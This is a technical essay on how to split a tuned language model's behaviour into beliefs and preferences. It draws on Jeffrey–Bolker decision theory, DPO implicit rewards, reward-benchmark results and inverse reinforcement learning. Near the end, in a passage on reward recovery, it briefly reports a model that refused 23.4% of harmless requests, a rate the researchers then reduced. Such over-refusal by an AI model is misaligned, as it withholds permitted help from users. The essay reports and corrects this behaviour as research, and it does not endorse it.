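U(A or B) = [ P(A) U(A) + P(B) U(B) ] / [ P(A) + P(B) ]

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains this rule with a picnic that will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Someone who likes Alder best, and thinks Buckeye very unlikely, should be almost as pleased to hear "Alder or Buckeye" as to hear "Alder".

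Because the average depends on probabilities, we can infer something about an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose A and B are equally desirable and C is worse. Then "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C" only if A and B are equally probable.

This information does not fix the probabilities. Let Q(A) = P(A) U(A). Bolker proved that another pair P′ and Q′ represents the same preferences exactly when

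P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP

for numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, every possible proposition has a positive P′, and P′ gives a certainty the probability 1. The new desirability is

**U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)**

which is called a fractional linear transformation of U. It preserves the order of any two propositions, because

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc) [ U(A) − U(B) ] / { [ cU(A) + d ] [ cU(B) + d ] }

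and every factor other than U(A) − U(B) is positive.

The table applies the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.6 and d = 1 to a person who cares only about the choice of park.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Alder or Buckeye | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Buckeye | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Alder or Cedar | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Buckeye or Cedar | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.60 | −0.42 |
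| Cedar | 0.25 | −1 | 0.10 | −2.5 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the six propositions in the same order. On the first account, Alder and Cedar are equally likely. On the second, Alder is four times as likely as Cedar, and Cedar is bad by much more than Alder is good.

This freedom is narrower than in the bridge bets. Each probability changes by a factor of 1 + 0.6U, so propositions with the same desirability keep their relative probabilities. State-dependent utility and the split of a language model's policy don't limit the new probabilities in this way. If a certainty has a desirability of zero, as here, b must be 0 and d must be 1, so only a and c can vary.

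### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Probabilities must stay positive, so 1 + cU must be positive for every proposition. In the example, this allows any c strictly between −1 and 1. If desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower bound, any c other than zero would make some probability negative, so the probabilities would be unique. Being unbounded in only one direction is not enough. Broome remarks that nobody has explained in intuitive terms what is special about preferences that are unbounded in both directions. An observer also could not establish that preferences are unbounded from a finite number of comparisons, since any finite list of desirabilities has a highest and a lowest member.

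*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another condition, which is to take judgments of comparative probability as basic instead of deriving them from preferences. In the picnic example, one such judgment would be enough to determine c. If the person regards Alder and Cedar as equally likely, then 0.25(1 + c) must equal 0.25(1 − c), so c is zero. But the person's beliefs were supposed to be inferred from the data, and this condition adds a fact about those beliefs to the data.

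Bradley enlarges the set of objects that the agent ranks to include conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is cancelled". Bradley sets the desirability of a certainty at zero and assumes that the desirability of "if f then h" is P(f) times the difference between the desirabilities of "f and h" and of f alone. If that difference is 10 and the conditional has a desirability of 4, the probability of f must be 0.4. With preferences over enough conditionals, the probabilities are unique, and the theories of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey become special cases. This result depends on the assumed proportionality, which Bradley calls more a choice of representational format than a requirement of rationality. That suggests the uniqueness is partly a matter of convention.

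### Probability and utility as directions

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described the Jeffrey–Bolker ambiguity in a form that can be drawn, and Abram Demski later developed the drawing from an idea of Scott Garrabrant's. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin with horizontal coordinate P and vertical coordinate Q. When A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. Since U = Q/P, a proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow, and the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow points further anticlockwise.

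Stretching, slanting or rotating the whole drawing without reflecting it does not change which arrows are anticlockwise of which. The arrows for Alder, Buckeye and Cedar end at (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, −0.25). The transformation in the table moves each endpoint sideways by 0.6 times its height, to (0.4, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0.1, −0.25).

For probabilities to be positive, all the arrows must lie on one side of some line through the origin. The direction perpendicular to that line can then serve as the probability axis. Usually many lines work, so there are many candidates for probability. If slopes are unbounded in both directions, the arrows come arbitrarily close to vertical both upwards and downwards, so only the vertical line works.

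In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right in one of two equally probable worlds. In the first world, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In the second, left is worth −0.5 and right 0.5. If the traveller is equally likely to take either path, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25. Rotating the drawing by 30 degrees changes these to about 0.97 and 0.29, so left is still better. Before the rotation, the path taken was no evidence about which world the traveller was in. After it, the probability of the first world is about 25% if the traveller goes left and 69% if the traveller goes right. The same preferences are therefore compatible with different beliefs about whether one's actions are evidence about the world.

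Watching the agent learn would not distinguish the original account from the transformed one. Nesov points out that the same rule updates both P and Q when new information arrives, so the two accounts continue to agree about every preference. Demski suggests that probability might therefore measure how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world, but a person who thinks of probability as a response to evidence has no reason to accept this interpretation of the mathematics.

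### Rival accounts or two notations?

Two pairs of probabilities and utilities that predict all the same choices might describe two different minds or the same mind in two ways. Elliott distinguishes constructivists, who regard preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way of describing patterns in them, from realists, who hold that credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. For a constructivist, the accounts with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) are equivalent descriptions of the same preferences. On this view, all splits that reproduce a language model's policy are equally correct.

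Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the degrees of belief in such representations need not even obey the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that 0.5 becomes 5.5. These numbers are not probabilities, but an agent who weights each utility by b − 1 makes the same choices, because every expected utility is nine times as large. Zynda proposed that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the possible representations share. On this view, an agent can think A more likely than B, but there is no fact about how much more likely.

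Meacham and Weisberg (2011) object in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that an ordering of credences leaves out too much. People decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that their credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second, and an ordering alone cannot express that difference.

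Zynda's test also seems to prove more than Zynda wanted. One account of the bridge bets makes "old" more likely than "new" and the other makes them equally likely, so the two accounts don't even share an ordering. Zynda could exclude state-dependent utilities, but that restriction would need a justification other than the agent's choices. Applied to a tuned model, the test leaves nothing of the belief part, since almost any reference model belongs to some split and the splits share only the policy. If the test is right, there would be no correct split, and no fact about whether the model says "yes" because it believes it or because of a reward, although there would still be a fact about how its developers trained it.

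Meacham and Weisberg draw a different lesson from the representation theorems. They argue that being representable in a certain way is no evidence of being that way. For example, one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the actions that keep her safe. A representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his actual credences and utilities.

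A critic could reply that the case is impossible, because a state that has no effect on what Holmes prefers is not a belief or a desire. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds a psychological assumption that is not in the theorem. They also argue that the assumption is implausible, because beliefs are connected to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room to avoid one.

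They also doubt that people maximise expected utility. Many shoppers would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A theorist can always explain this by adding a taste for bargains to the utility function, but then utility is just what remains of preference after accounting for belief. A language model's implicit reward is also a remainder, because it is calculated from the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's.

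Their argument implies that even if a split into beliefs and preferences reproduces a tuned model's policy exactly, that is no reason to believe the split. One split may be correct, or the model may have no beliefs and preferences of the required kind, and only evidence about how the model works could settle the question. The critic's reply has somewhat more force here than in the case of Holmes, because a language model does little except produce text and has no known equivalent of leaving the room. But models with the same policy may still differ in their internal states.

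Elliott is also a realist, but thinks some representations differ only in notation, as scales of length can. Metres add, so rods of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres when laid end to end. If we instead write each length as 10 to the power of its metres, the rods become 100 and 1,000, and we multiply them to get 100,000. Both scales describe the same facts about the rods. In the same way, Elliott counts Zynda's 9p + 1 as another notation for p. This also answers the argument that only shared features are real, because addition is meaningful for metres even though the other scale does not use it.

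Under Elliott's test, two representations are the same if one can be turned into the other by converting credences and utilities separately, each by a fixed rule, while preserving how they determine preferences. The two accounts of the bridge bets fail this test because the utility of £100 changes from 10 to 6.25 if the bridge is old and to 25 if it is new, and no rule that takes only the number 10 as input can produce both. They therefore describe different psychologies that lead to the same choices. Elliott reaches a similar verdict about attitudes to risk. On the standard interpretation, an agent who has a credence of 0.25 in an event but gives it a weight of 0.5 when choosing differs from one who has a credence of 0.5 and no special attitude to risk.

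Most of the ambiguity in a language model's policy also remains after this test. Adding 5 to every reward only changes the notation, but replacing the uniform reference with the one that leans to "yes" does more than that, because ⅓ would have to become 0.8 for one answer and 0.1 for another. If the model has a belief part and a preference part, at most one of these splits describes them correctly, and the test does not identify which. An interpreter might follow a principle of charity and choose the split that makes the model most reasonable, but that would be a further assumption.

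A constructivist can object that Elliott's test assumes the disputed claim that credences and utilities are separate factors that jointly cause preferences. This objection is harder to dismiss for language models than for people. The training process does have two separate factors, since developers can combine any reference model with any reward. But the finished network may not have them, because tuning alters the same weights that produced the reference model's predictions. If nothing in the network corresponds to the two factors, Elliott's kind of realism implies that no split is correct.

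## Using training history to fix the reference model

Developers usually have saved copies of a language model from before it was tuned, which gives them information that someone who only observes the tuned model's choices lacks. This suggests a way to choose one split between beliefs and preferences from the many that fit the model's output probabilities.

1. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction and nothing else, so the pretrained checkpoint holds the model's beliefs.
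2. Tuning adds preferences and leaves those beliefs as they were.
3. Tuning reaches the optimum of reward with a KL penalty for moving away from that checkpoint.

If all three premises hold, the preference part is β log(π/q), where q is the pretrained checkpoint. For example, if the pretrained checkpoint was the reference in the first history of the bridge answer, the model leans towards "no" but says "yes" because of the reward. This conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that a given change affects only one of the two parts.

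### Scoring answers with and without the reference

Tests of DPO models as judges of answers provide some evidence that training history carries information. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A judge succeeds if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Most pairs, such as correct code and a version with a bug, come from curated sources rather than people's votes.

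The researchers scored answers by the log ratio between the tuned model and its reference, then by the tuned model's log-probability alone. Using log-probability alone is equivalent to using a reference that gives every complete answer the same probability. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from dropping the reference.

| Model | Log ratio (% right) | Log-probability alone (% right) | Change on safety | Change on reasoning |
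|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 78.6 | 65.6 | −31.0 | +0.6 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 76.1 | 61.3 | −32.1 | +5.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 74.9 | 61.4 | −34.0 | +3.4 |
| Matter 0.1 7B | 72.7 | 59.6 | −23.1 | 0.0 |
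| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 72.0 | 65.3 | −30.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 70.2 | 60.2 | −16.9 | +3.1 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

Every model did worse overall without its reference, and the average fell from 74.5% to 62.9%. The losses were largest on safety, where the better answer is usually to refuse a harmful request. On reasoning, which consists of code and mathematics, 11 of the 14 models did slightly better without the reference. This pattern fits the checkpoint proposal. Tuning plausibly added the tendency to refuse, while a pretrained model already contains a good deal of information about correct code, and dividing by the reference cancels some of that information.

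The reference also has to be the one used in training. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar base model, accuracy fell to about chance. This would be expected if two base models differ more over a long answer than tuning changes either of them. The method therefore depends on records of which reference was used, but the developers of Mixtral and the Qwen models had disclosed only that they used DPO.

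*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, good and bad, and the bad ones often contained only a subtle error. Four DPO models shared one reference, Tulu 2 13B, but were trained on different preference data. The last column shows a conventional reward model trained on the same data.

| Training data | Log ratio (% right) | Log-probability alone (% right) | Separate reward model (% right) |
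|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | 62.1 | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange (answers from question sites) | 59.9 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | 58.8 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes between chatbots) | 57.5 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

The models in these two tests are now outdated, but the main reason for the drop does not depend on their age. DPO adjusts the log ratio to fit the comparisons, so discarding the reference means no longer measuring the quantity that DPO fitted. The same drop would be likely even if earlier tuning had trained preferences into the reference. The results therefore show that the true reference helps reveal what a DPO run learned, but they do not show that the reference contains the model's beliefs.

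The log ratio is also an uneven guide to what people like. On older collections of real human votes, Lambert and colleagues found that leading DPO models scored between about 48% and 56%, while the best conventional reward models reached about 75%. (The voters were generally not the source of the DPO models' training data, so a mismatch is not proof of failure.)

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark, found a similar weakness. Zhou and Li wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of them. For example, a lawyer drafting a document and a speaker addressing teenagers both want to know what armed robbery is, but they need it explained differently. The log ratio of a DPO version of Tulu 3 8B ranked the fitting answer higher in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 62.7% for a conventional reward model from the same family. Among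 all four answers, the log ratio ranked the fitting one first 31.1% of the time and the reward model did so 39.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

Log-probability without a reference did better than the DPO log ratio, getting 61.3% of pairs and 37.2% of four-way choices right, but it came from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhou and Li did not test the Tulu model without its reference, so the comparison cannot isolate the reference's effect. The DPO log ratio may have done worse because its reference had already learned to follow instructions, so dividing by it cancelled much of the tendency to give users the style they ask for. If so, this split would count that tendency as belief, although it seems more like a preference.

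### Preferences in pretraining text

The first premise is doubtful because pretraining text is full of its writers' preferences. People recommend, flatter, complain and take sides, and a model that predicts their writing well reproduces these preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found value biases in the differences between two untuned base models.

A defender of the proposal can reply that predicting praise is a belief about writers, not a preference for what they praise. This is reasonable as long as the model only forecasts text. But suppose the pretrained model says "yes" with probability 0.6 because people who write about local bridges enjoy calling them old. If tuning then rewards all three answers equally, the tuned model will still say "yes" six times out of ten. The proposal attributes no preference to it, although its answers follow a taste it picked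 up from the writers.

It is hard to tell whether the model has adopted this taste or only predicts it in others. We cannot tell from the pretrained model's probabilities, because a pretrained model is also a policy, and an observer can split it into a reference and a reward like any other policy. An observer who treats the whole checkpoint as belief is choosing not to split it further.

### Which checkpoint?

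The proposal also needs a reason to prefer the pretrained checkpoint to later ones. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the standard recipe for a model that summarises Reddit posts:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 116,722 examples of summaries written by people.
2. Copy the fine-tuned model and train the copy on people's comparisons of summaries, so that it becomes a reward model.
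3. Train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on that reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from where this step began.

The formula for the optimal policy therefore holds with the fine-tuned model as q, while the first premise requires the pretrained one.

The choice of reference checkpoint affects what counts as a preference. The summaries in the first step were all short, at most 48 tokens by one count, because earlier researchers had filtered them by length. A model that imitates them learns to be brief. That brevity belongs to the preference part if the reference is the pretrained checkpoint, but to the belief part if the reference is the fine-tuned checkpoint, even though it reflects what the researchers wanted from a summary.

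Further rounds of training add more candidates. Suppose the model of the running example passed through three checkpoints before reaching its final probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1 and the constant set to zero, the log ratios are:

| Checkpoint used as the reference | Its probabilities (yes, no, unsure) | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Reward for "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
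| Pretrained | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Instruction-tuned | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.41 | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |

The preference part favours "yes" in the first row, treats "yes" and "no" alike in the second, and favours "no" in the third. All three rows are correct, because each describes the change from a checkpoint that existed to the final model. The changes also add up. The log ratio for "yes" rose by 0.29 between the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints, and adding the later rise of 0.41 gives the 0.69 in the first row, apart from rounding.

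Using the end of pretraining as the reference has to rest on the first premise, that training up to that point produced beliefs and only beliefs. We can't justify it by preferring the earliest checkpoint on the grounds that it has had the least training on rewards, because the earliest checkpoint is the network with random weights, before pretraining. If that network gives all tokens roughly equal probability, using it as the reference would count everything the model has learned as preference, including facts such as the capital of France.

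### Facts learned during tuning

The second premise fails whenever tuning teaches the model something. Suppose developers reward correct answers to a history quiz, and the answer key gives 1890 as the year the bridge opened. Training raises the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 0.6. The model may now have better information about the bridge, but the log ratio is 0.69, and it would be the same if the probability had risen by this amount because human raters liked hearing "yes".

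Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* how much knowledge a log ratio can contain. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes through a network of points. Only the better route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. The log ratio between the trained model and the same model before this training then identified the true cycle in 99.3% of new pairs. Under the checkpoint proposal, this skill is part of the model's preferences. A defender could say that the model merely prefers cycles, but it must be able to recognise them, and it probably learned much of that ability in training.

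The same model did not produce a single correct cycle when asked to generate one. This is possible because the implicit reward is based on a log ratio, which measures relative change. Multiplying the reference probabilities of the correct answers by exp(δ/β) and normalising gives every correct answer a reward δ higher than every incorrect one. If the correct answers together had a probability of one in a million and δ equals β, they end up with less than three in a million, so the model almost always outputs a wrong answer even though the implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

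### Training that stops early

The third premise requires that training has reached the optimum. Before that point, the log ratio can rank answers differently from the reward used in training.

Take a reference of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and let the rewards be 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 1.5 for "unsure". The average reward under the reference is 0.45. If each answer has its own logit, one step of gradient ascent changes that logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. With a step size of 1, the changes are:

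- "yes": 0.3 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.165
- "no": 0.6 × (0 − 0.45) = −0.27
- "unsure": 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.45) = 0.105

After normalising, the log ratios are 0.25, −0.19 and 0.19. "Yes" has the highest implicit reward, although "unsure" received a higher reward in training, because the probabilities of common answers change faster. Training to the optimum would correct the order, but an observer with only the two checkpoints cannot tell whether training got that far.

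### Log ratios on new wordings

In a real network, the same weights determine the probabilities of all answers, so training on some answers also changes the probabilities of others. Razin and colleagues studied this by comparing two kinds of reward model trained from the same language model on the same data with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit reward model uses the log ratio as its score.

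In one experiment, researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement when a prompt asked whether the model agreed. Both kinds preferred agreement every time on the original replies. When tested on paraphrased replies to new prompts, the explicit models still preferred agreement 100% of the time, but the implicit models did so only 1.9% of the time. The preference the implicit models had learned was largely limited to the trained wordings.

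The cause is easiest to see when answers are one token long and training changes only the last layer of the network. Training on "yes" over "no" raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no". The logits of "correct" and "incorrect" do not change, so these two words keep equal log ratios, and the implicit reward cannot rank them. An explicit reward model can rank them if the network represents "correct" much as it represents "yes". In longer answers, the implicit reward can even move the wrong way, because making one token more probable tends to make other tokens that would fit in the same place less probable, and paraphrases contain many such tokens.

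Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat data.

| Test | Explicit reward (% right) | Implicit reward (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated pairs | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues expect that their weakness elsewhere has other causes too. The reference model does not explain that weakness, because implicit rewards trained without one from the start had it as well. This is consistent with the RewardBench results, where the researchers removed a reference model that had been used in training.

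These findings make it difficult to read the log ratio as a record of preferences. If it were one, the models in the paraphrase experiment would have preferred to agree when using the wording of eight familiar replies and to disagree otherwise. It seems more likely that the log ratio combines what training rewarded with side effects of how the network learns than that the models' preferences are about strings of tokens rather than meanings. The second premise does not account for these side effects, which are neither beliefs nor preferences.

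### Recovering a training objective from behaviour

Despite these problems, comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a lot about how developers trained it. Two recent methods do this using only samples of text. Suppose that one of two answers, a and b, comes from the tuned model and the other from its predecessor, and a classifier has to guess which is which. If the tuned policy is the KL-regularised optimum, the odds that a is the tuned model's answer are

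exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

because the predecessor's probabilities and the normalising constant both cancel. For "yes" and "no" with rewards of 0.69 and −0.69 and β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1. A classifier that learns to guess well has therefore learned the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.

*The Alignment Auditor* applies this idea to small models of up to about a billion parameters. The researchers tuned them to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from paired outputs. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and computed a probability distribution over the weights, which they updated with each new batch of data.

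They check the answer in three ways. They measure whether the distribution narrows as data arrive. They add irrelevant keywords to see whether the inferred reward becomes less certain, as it should, or depends on those keywords with high certainty. They also retrain the original model on the inferred reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one. Retraining is the most informative check, because the distribution's width is calculated by assuming both the choice rule, as noted earlier, and the predecessor. The distribution would narrow in the same way around the log ratio to a different predecessor.

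In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on larger models, using five known reward models. They tuned Llama-2-7B on each reward model, then trained a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set that also included four answers from the model before tuning. They used the network's scores as the recovered reward.

The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could compare them directly with the recovered ones. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the recovered and true rewards ranked the two answers in the same order in 84% to 88% of pairs. This is good evidence that behaviour before and after tuning can reveal what tuning rewarded, at least when developers used one reward and one known starting point.

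They then retrained the predecessor on the recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the retrained model's answers to the original tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In a comparison of methods, the true reward rose from 2.15 for the predecessor to 4.41 for the retrained model, close to the original tuned model's 4.55. The probabilities matched less well. Retraining reduced the KL divergence from the original tuned model by only about half, from 0.046 to 0.024.

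Researchers can also use the recovered reward to find and reduce bad behaviour. Beigi and colleagues studied a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, and traced high reward scores to 22 features, including restatement and unnecessary caveats. They cut another model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% by penalising such features. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less suited to faults nobody has anticipated.

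Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards fit the same policy, and aim only to recover one that explains the change in behaviour. Their retraining check has the same limit, because it starts from the true predecessor and so tests the recovered reward together with that starting point. Any other reference model, paired with its matching reward, would lead to the same policy. Comparing the recovered reward directly with a known one is a stricter test, but the known reward is the one developers applied, and the model may not have adopted it as its own preference.

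### History and the model's present state

A model's training history can establish which reference model and reward were used to tune it. This determines how the current model divides into beliefs and preferences only if we also assume that tuning did not change the beliefs.

Two developers could follow the two histories of the bridge answer and end up with exactly the same weights, though this is extremely unlikely. If a model's beliefs and preferences depend only on its present state, the two networks have the same ones. Yet the checkpoint proposal attributes a preference for "yes" to the first network and none to the second.

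A defender could argue that a model's beliefs depend on its training history itself, and not only on its present state. Hofweber and colleagues hold a view of this kind, tying belief to the standard that training sets. But their version does not help the proposal, because it implies that an ordinary pretrained checkpoint has no beliefs.

Training history could still be useful evidence of what a tuned model believes. If researchers knew that tuning usually preserves a network's old predictions and adds a separate mechanism that overrides them, the pretrained checkpoint would be a good guide to the tuned model's beliefs. The log ratio between the two models' probabilities cannot establish this, because it is the same whether tuning overrode the old predictions or erased them. Similarly, if a witness changes their answer from "no" to "yes" after taking a bribe, the bribe explains the change,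 but the witness may since have come to believe the new answer.

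## Using changes in goals, environments and evidence

Comparing a tuned model with its predecessor shows what changed, but not whether its beliefs or its preferences changed. Researchers can also compare one agent's behaviour under different conditions. If they change only the agent's goal, its beliefs should stay the same, and how its behaviour changes may reveal those beliefs.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's policy, goal and world model are related. A world model is a set of predictions about what each action will lead to. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer a goal. The paper adds the remaining case, inferring a world model from an agent's policy and goals. Each task starts from two of the three items, but someone who reads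 a language model's output probabilities has only the policy.

### Inferring a world model from known goals

In this setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. Researchers give the agent a goal, such as reaching several states in a certain order. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence.

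Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational, only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. This condition is a regret bound, since it limits how far the agent falls short of the best, and δ is the maximum failure rate. They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

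|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [ (n − 1)(1 − δ) ] )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.04, the error is at most 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 50. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take a depth of about 5,200.

The estimate comes from goals that the agent can achieve in two ways:

1. Choose a state, an action and one possible result of that action.
2. Tell the agent to try the action n times. It succeeds if it pursues "at most r" and the result occurs at most r times, or if it pursues "more than r" and the result occurs more often than that. Its actions show which of the two it is pursuing.
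3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to n, and note where the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

A perfect agent switches at the median number of times the result occurs, which is close to nP. With ten trials and P = 0.3, for example, the result occurs at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so the agent switches at r = 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36.

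The inference depends on the agent caring only about the stated goal. Suppose another agent thinks the probability is 0.4, but values success by "more than r" half as much as success by "at most r". It also switches at r = 3, so an observer would attribute the wrong belief to it. The regret bound excludes this agent if δ is small enough, because at r = 3 the agent chooses a 38% chance of success when 62% is available, a failure rate of 0.38.

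The theorem recovers the true probabilities, because an agent that often succeeds must be roughly right about them. Richens and colleagues also give a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs by measuring success against its world model instead of the real environment. The error bound is the same, but the assumption is harder to check, because researchers can count how often an agent succeeds but not how often it would succeed if its beliefs were true.

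The method also needs goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. This limits the method's use on a single answer, such as the reply to the bridge question.

The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so no useful regret bound held. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This is encouraging, though the environment was far simpler than anything a language model deals with.

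Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that if a suboptimal agent's action depends only on its current state and goal, then for any regret bound, the agent will exceed that bound on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time. For example, an agent that shops online may know exactly what happens when it logs in but very little about pages it never uses.

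Their method compares "exactly r times" with "exactly r + 1 times". The second is more likely whenever P(n + 1) is greater than r + 1. The first r at which a perfect agent prefers "exactly r" therefore places P between r/(n + 1) and (r + 1)/(n + 1), and the midpoint is wrong by at most 1/[2(n + 1)]. For an agent with a failure rate δ below one half, the bound becomes

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [ 2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ) ] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

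With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, this bound is about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the earlier one. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so the advantage disappears for very deep goals. The procedure takes the true probability as an input and certifies a transition only if that value is in the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore confirm that an agent's expectations are correct only where the facts are already known.

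### Inferring a reward from two environments

An agent may choose an action because it pays immediately or because it leads somewhere good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how a second environment can separate these reasons. Their agents maximise reward plus entropy and multiply the value of each further step by a discount factor γ. The log-odds of action a over action b in state s are then

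log[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = [ r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ(V_a − V_b) ] / β

where V_a is the average value of the state that follows a. A single policy leaves these values open, as the shaping examples showed.

Suppose that β = 1 and the log-odds are 0.5 for an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) and 1.4 for an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.9. The first agent's log-odds depend only on immediate reward, so the immediate reward for a is 0.5 higher than for b. The remaining 0.9 in the second agent's log-odds is the difference in future value multiplied by γ, so the states that follow a are worth 1 more on average than those that follow b.

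The general theorem covers two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Writing out the reward for both agents gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. If the two environments differ enough, these equations fix the reward up to a single constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition on the rank of a matrix that researchers can check directly to see whether the environments differ enough to identify the reward. The paper also shows that no number of agents or environments identifies the reward if some part of the state changes independently of the agent and of everything else. For example, an agent may receive a bonus on every sunny day, but it cannot affect the weather, so researchers cannot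 infer the bonus from its choices.

When a language model is tuned with an objective that includes a reference model q, the reward enters the equations only as part of the sum r(s,a) + β log q(a|s). Data from two environments can therefore identify this sum, but not how much each term contributes. The two histories of the bridge answer, for example, give the same sum, so no environment would distinguish them. Changing the environment separates present reward from future reward, but that does not separate belief from preference.

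### Why the no-free-lunch theorem still holds

These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that an agent's reward remains undetermined even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. If we include the goal and the environment in the description of the situation, everything the agent does across a hundred environments forms one large policy. A planner that returns this policy for every reward still fits all the data.

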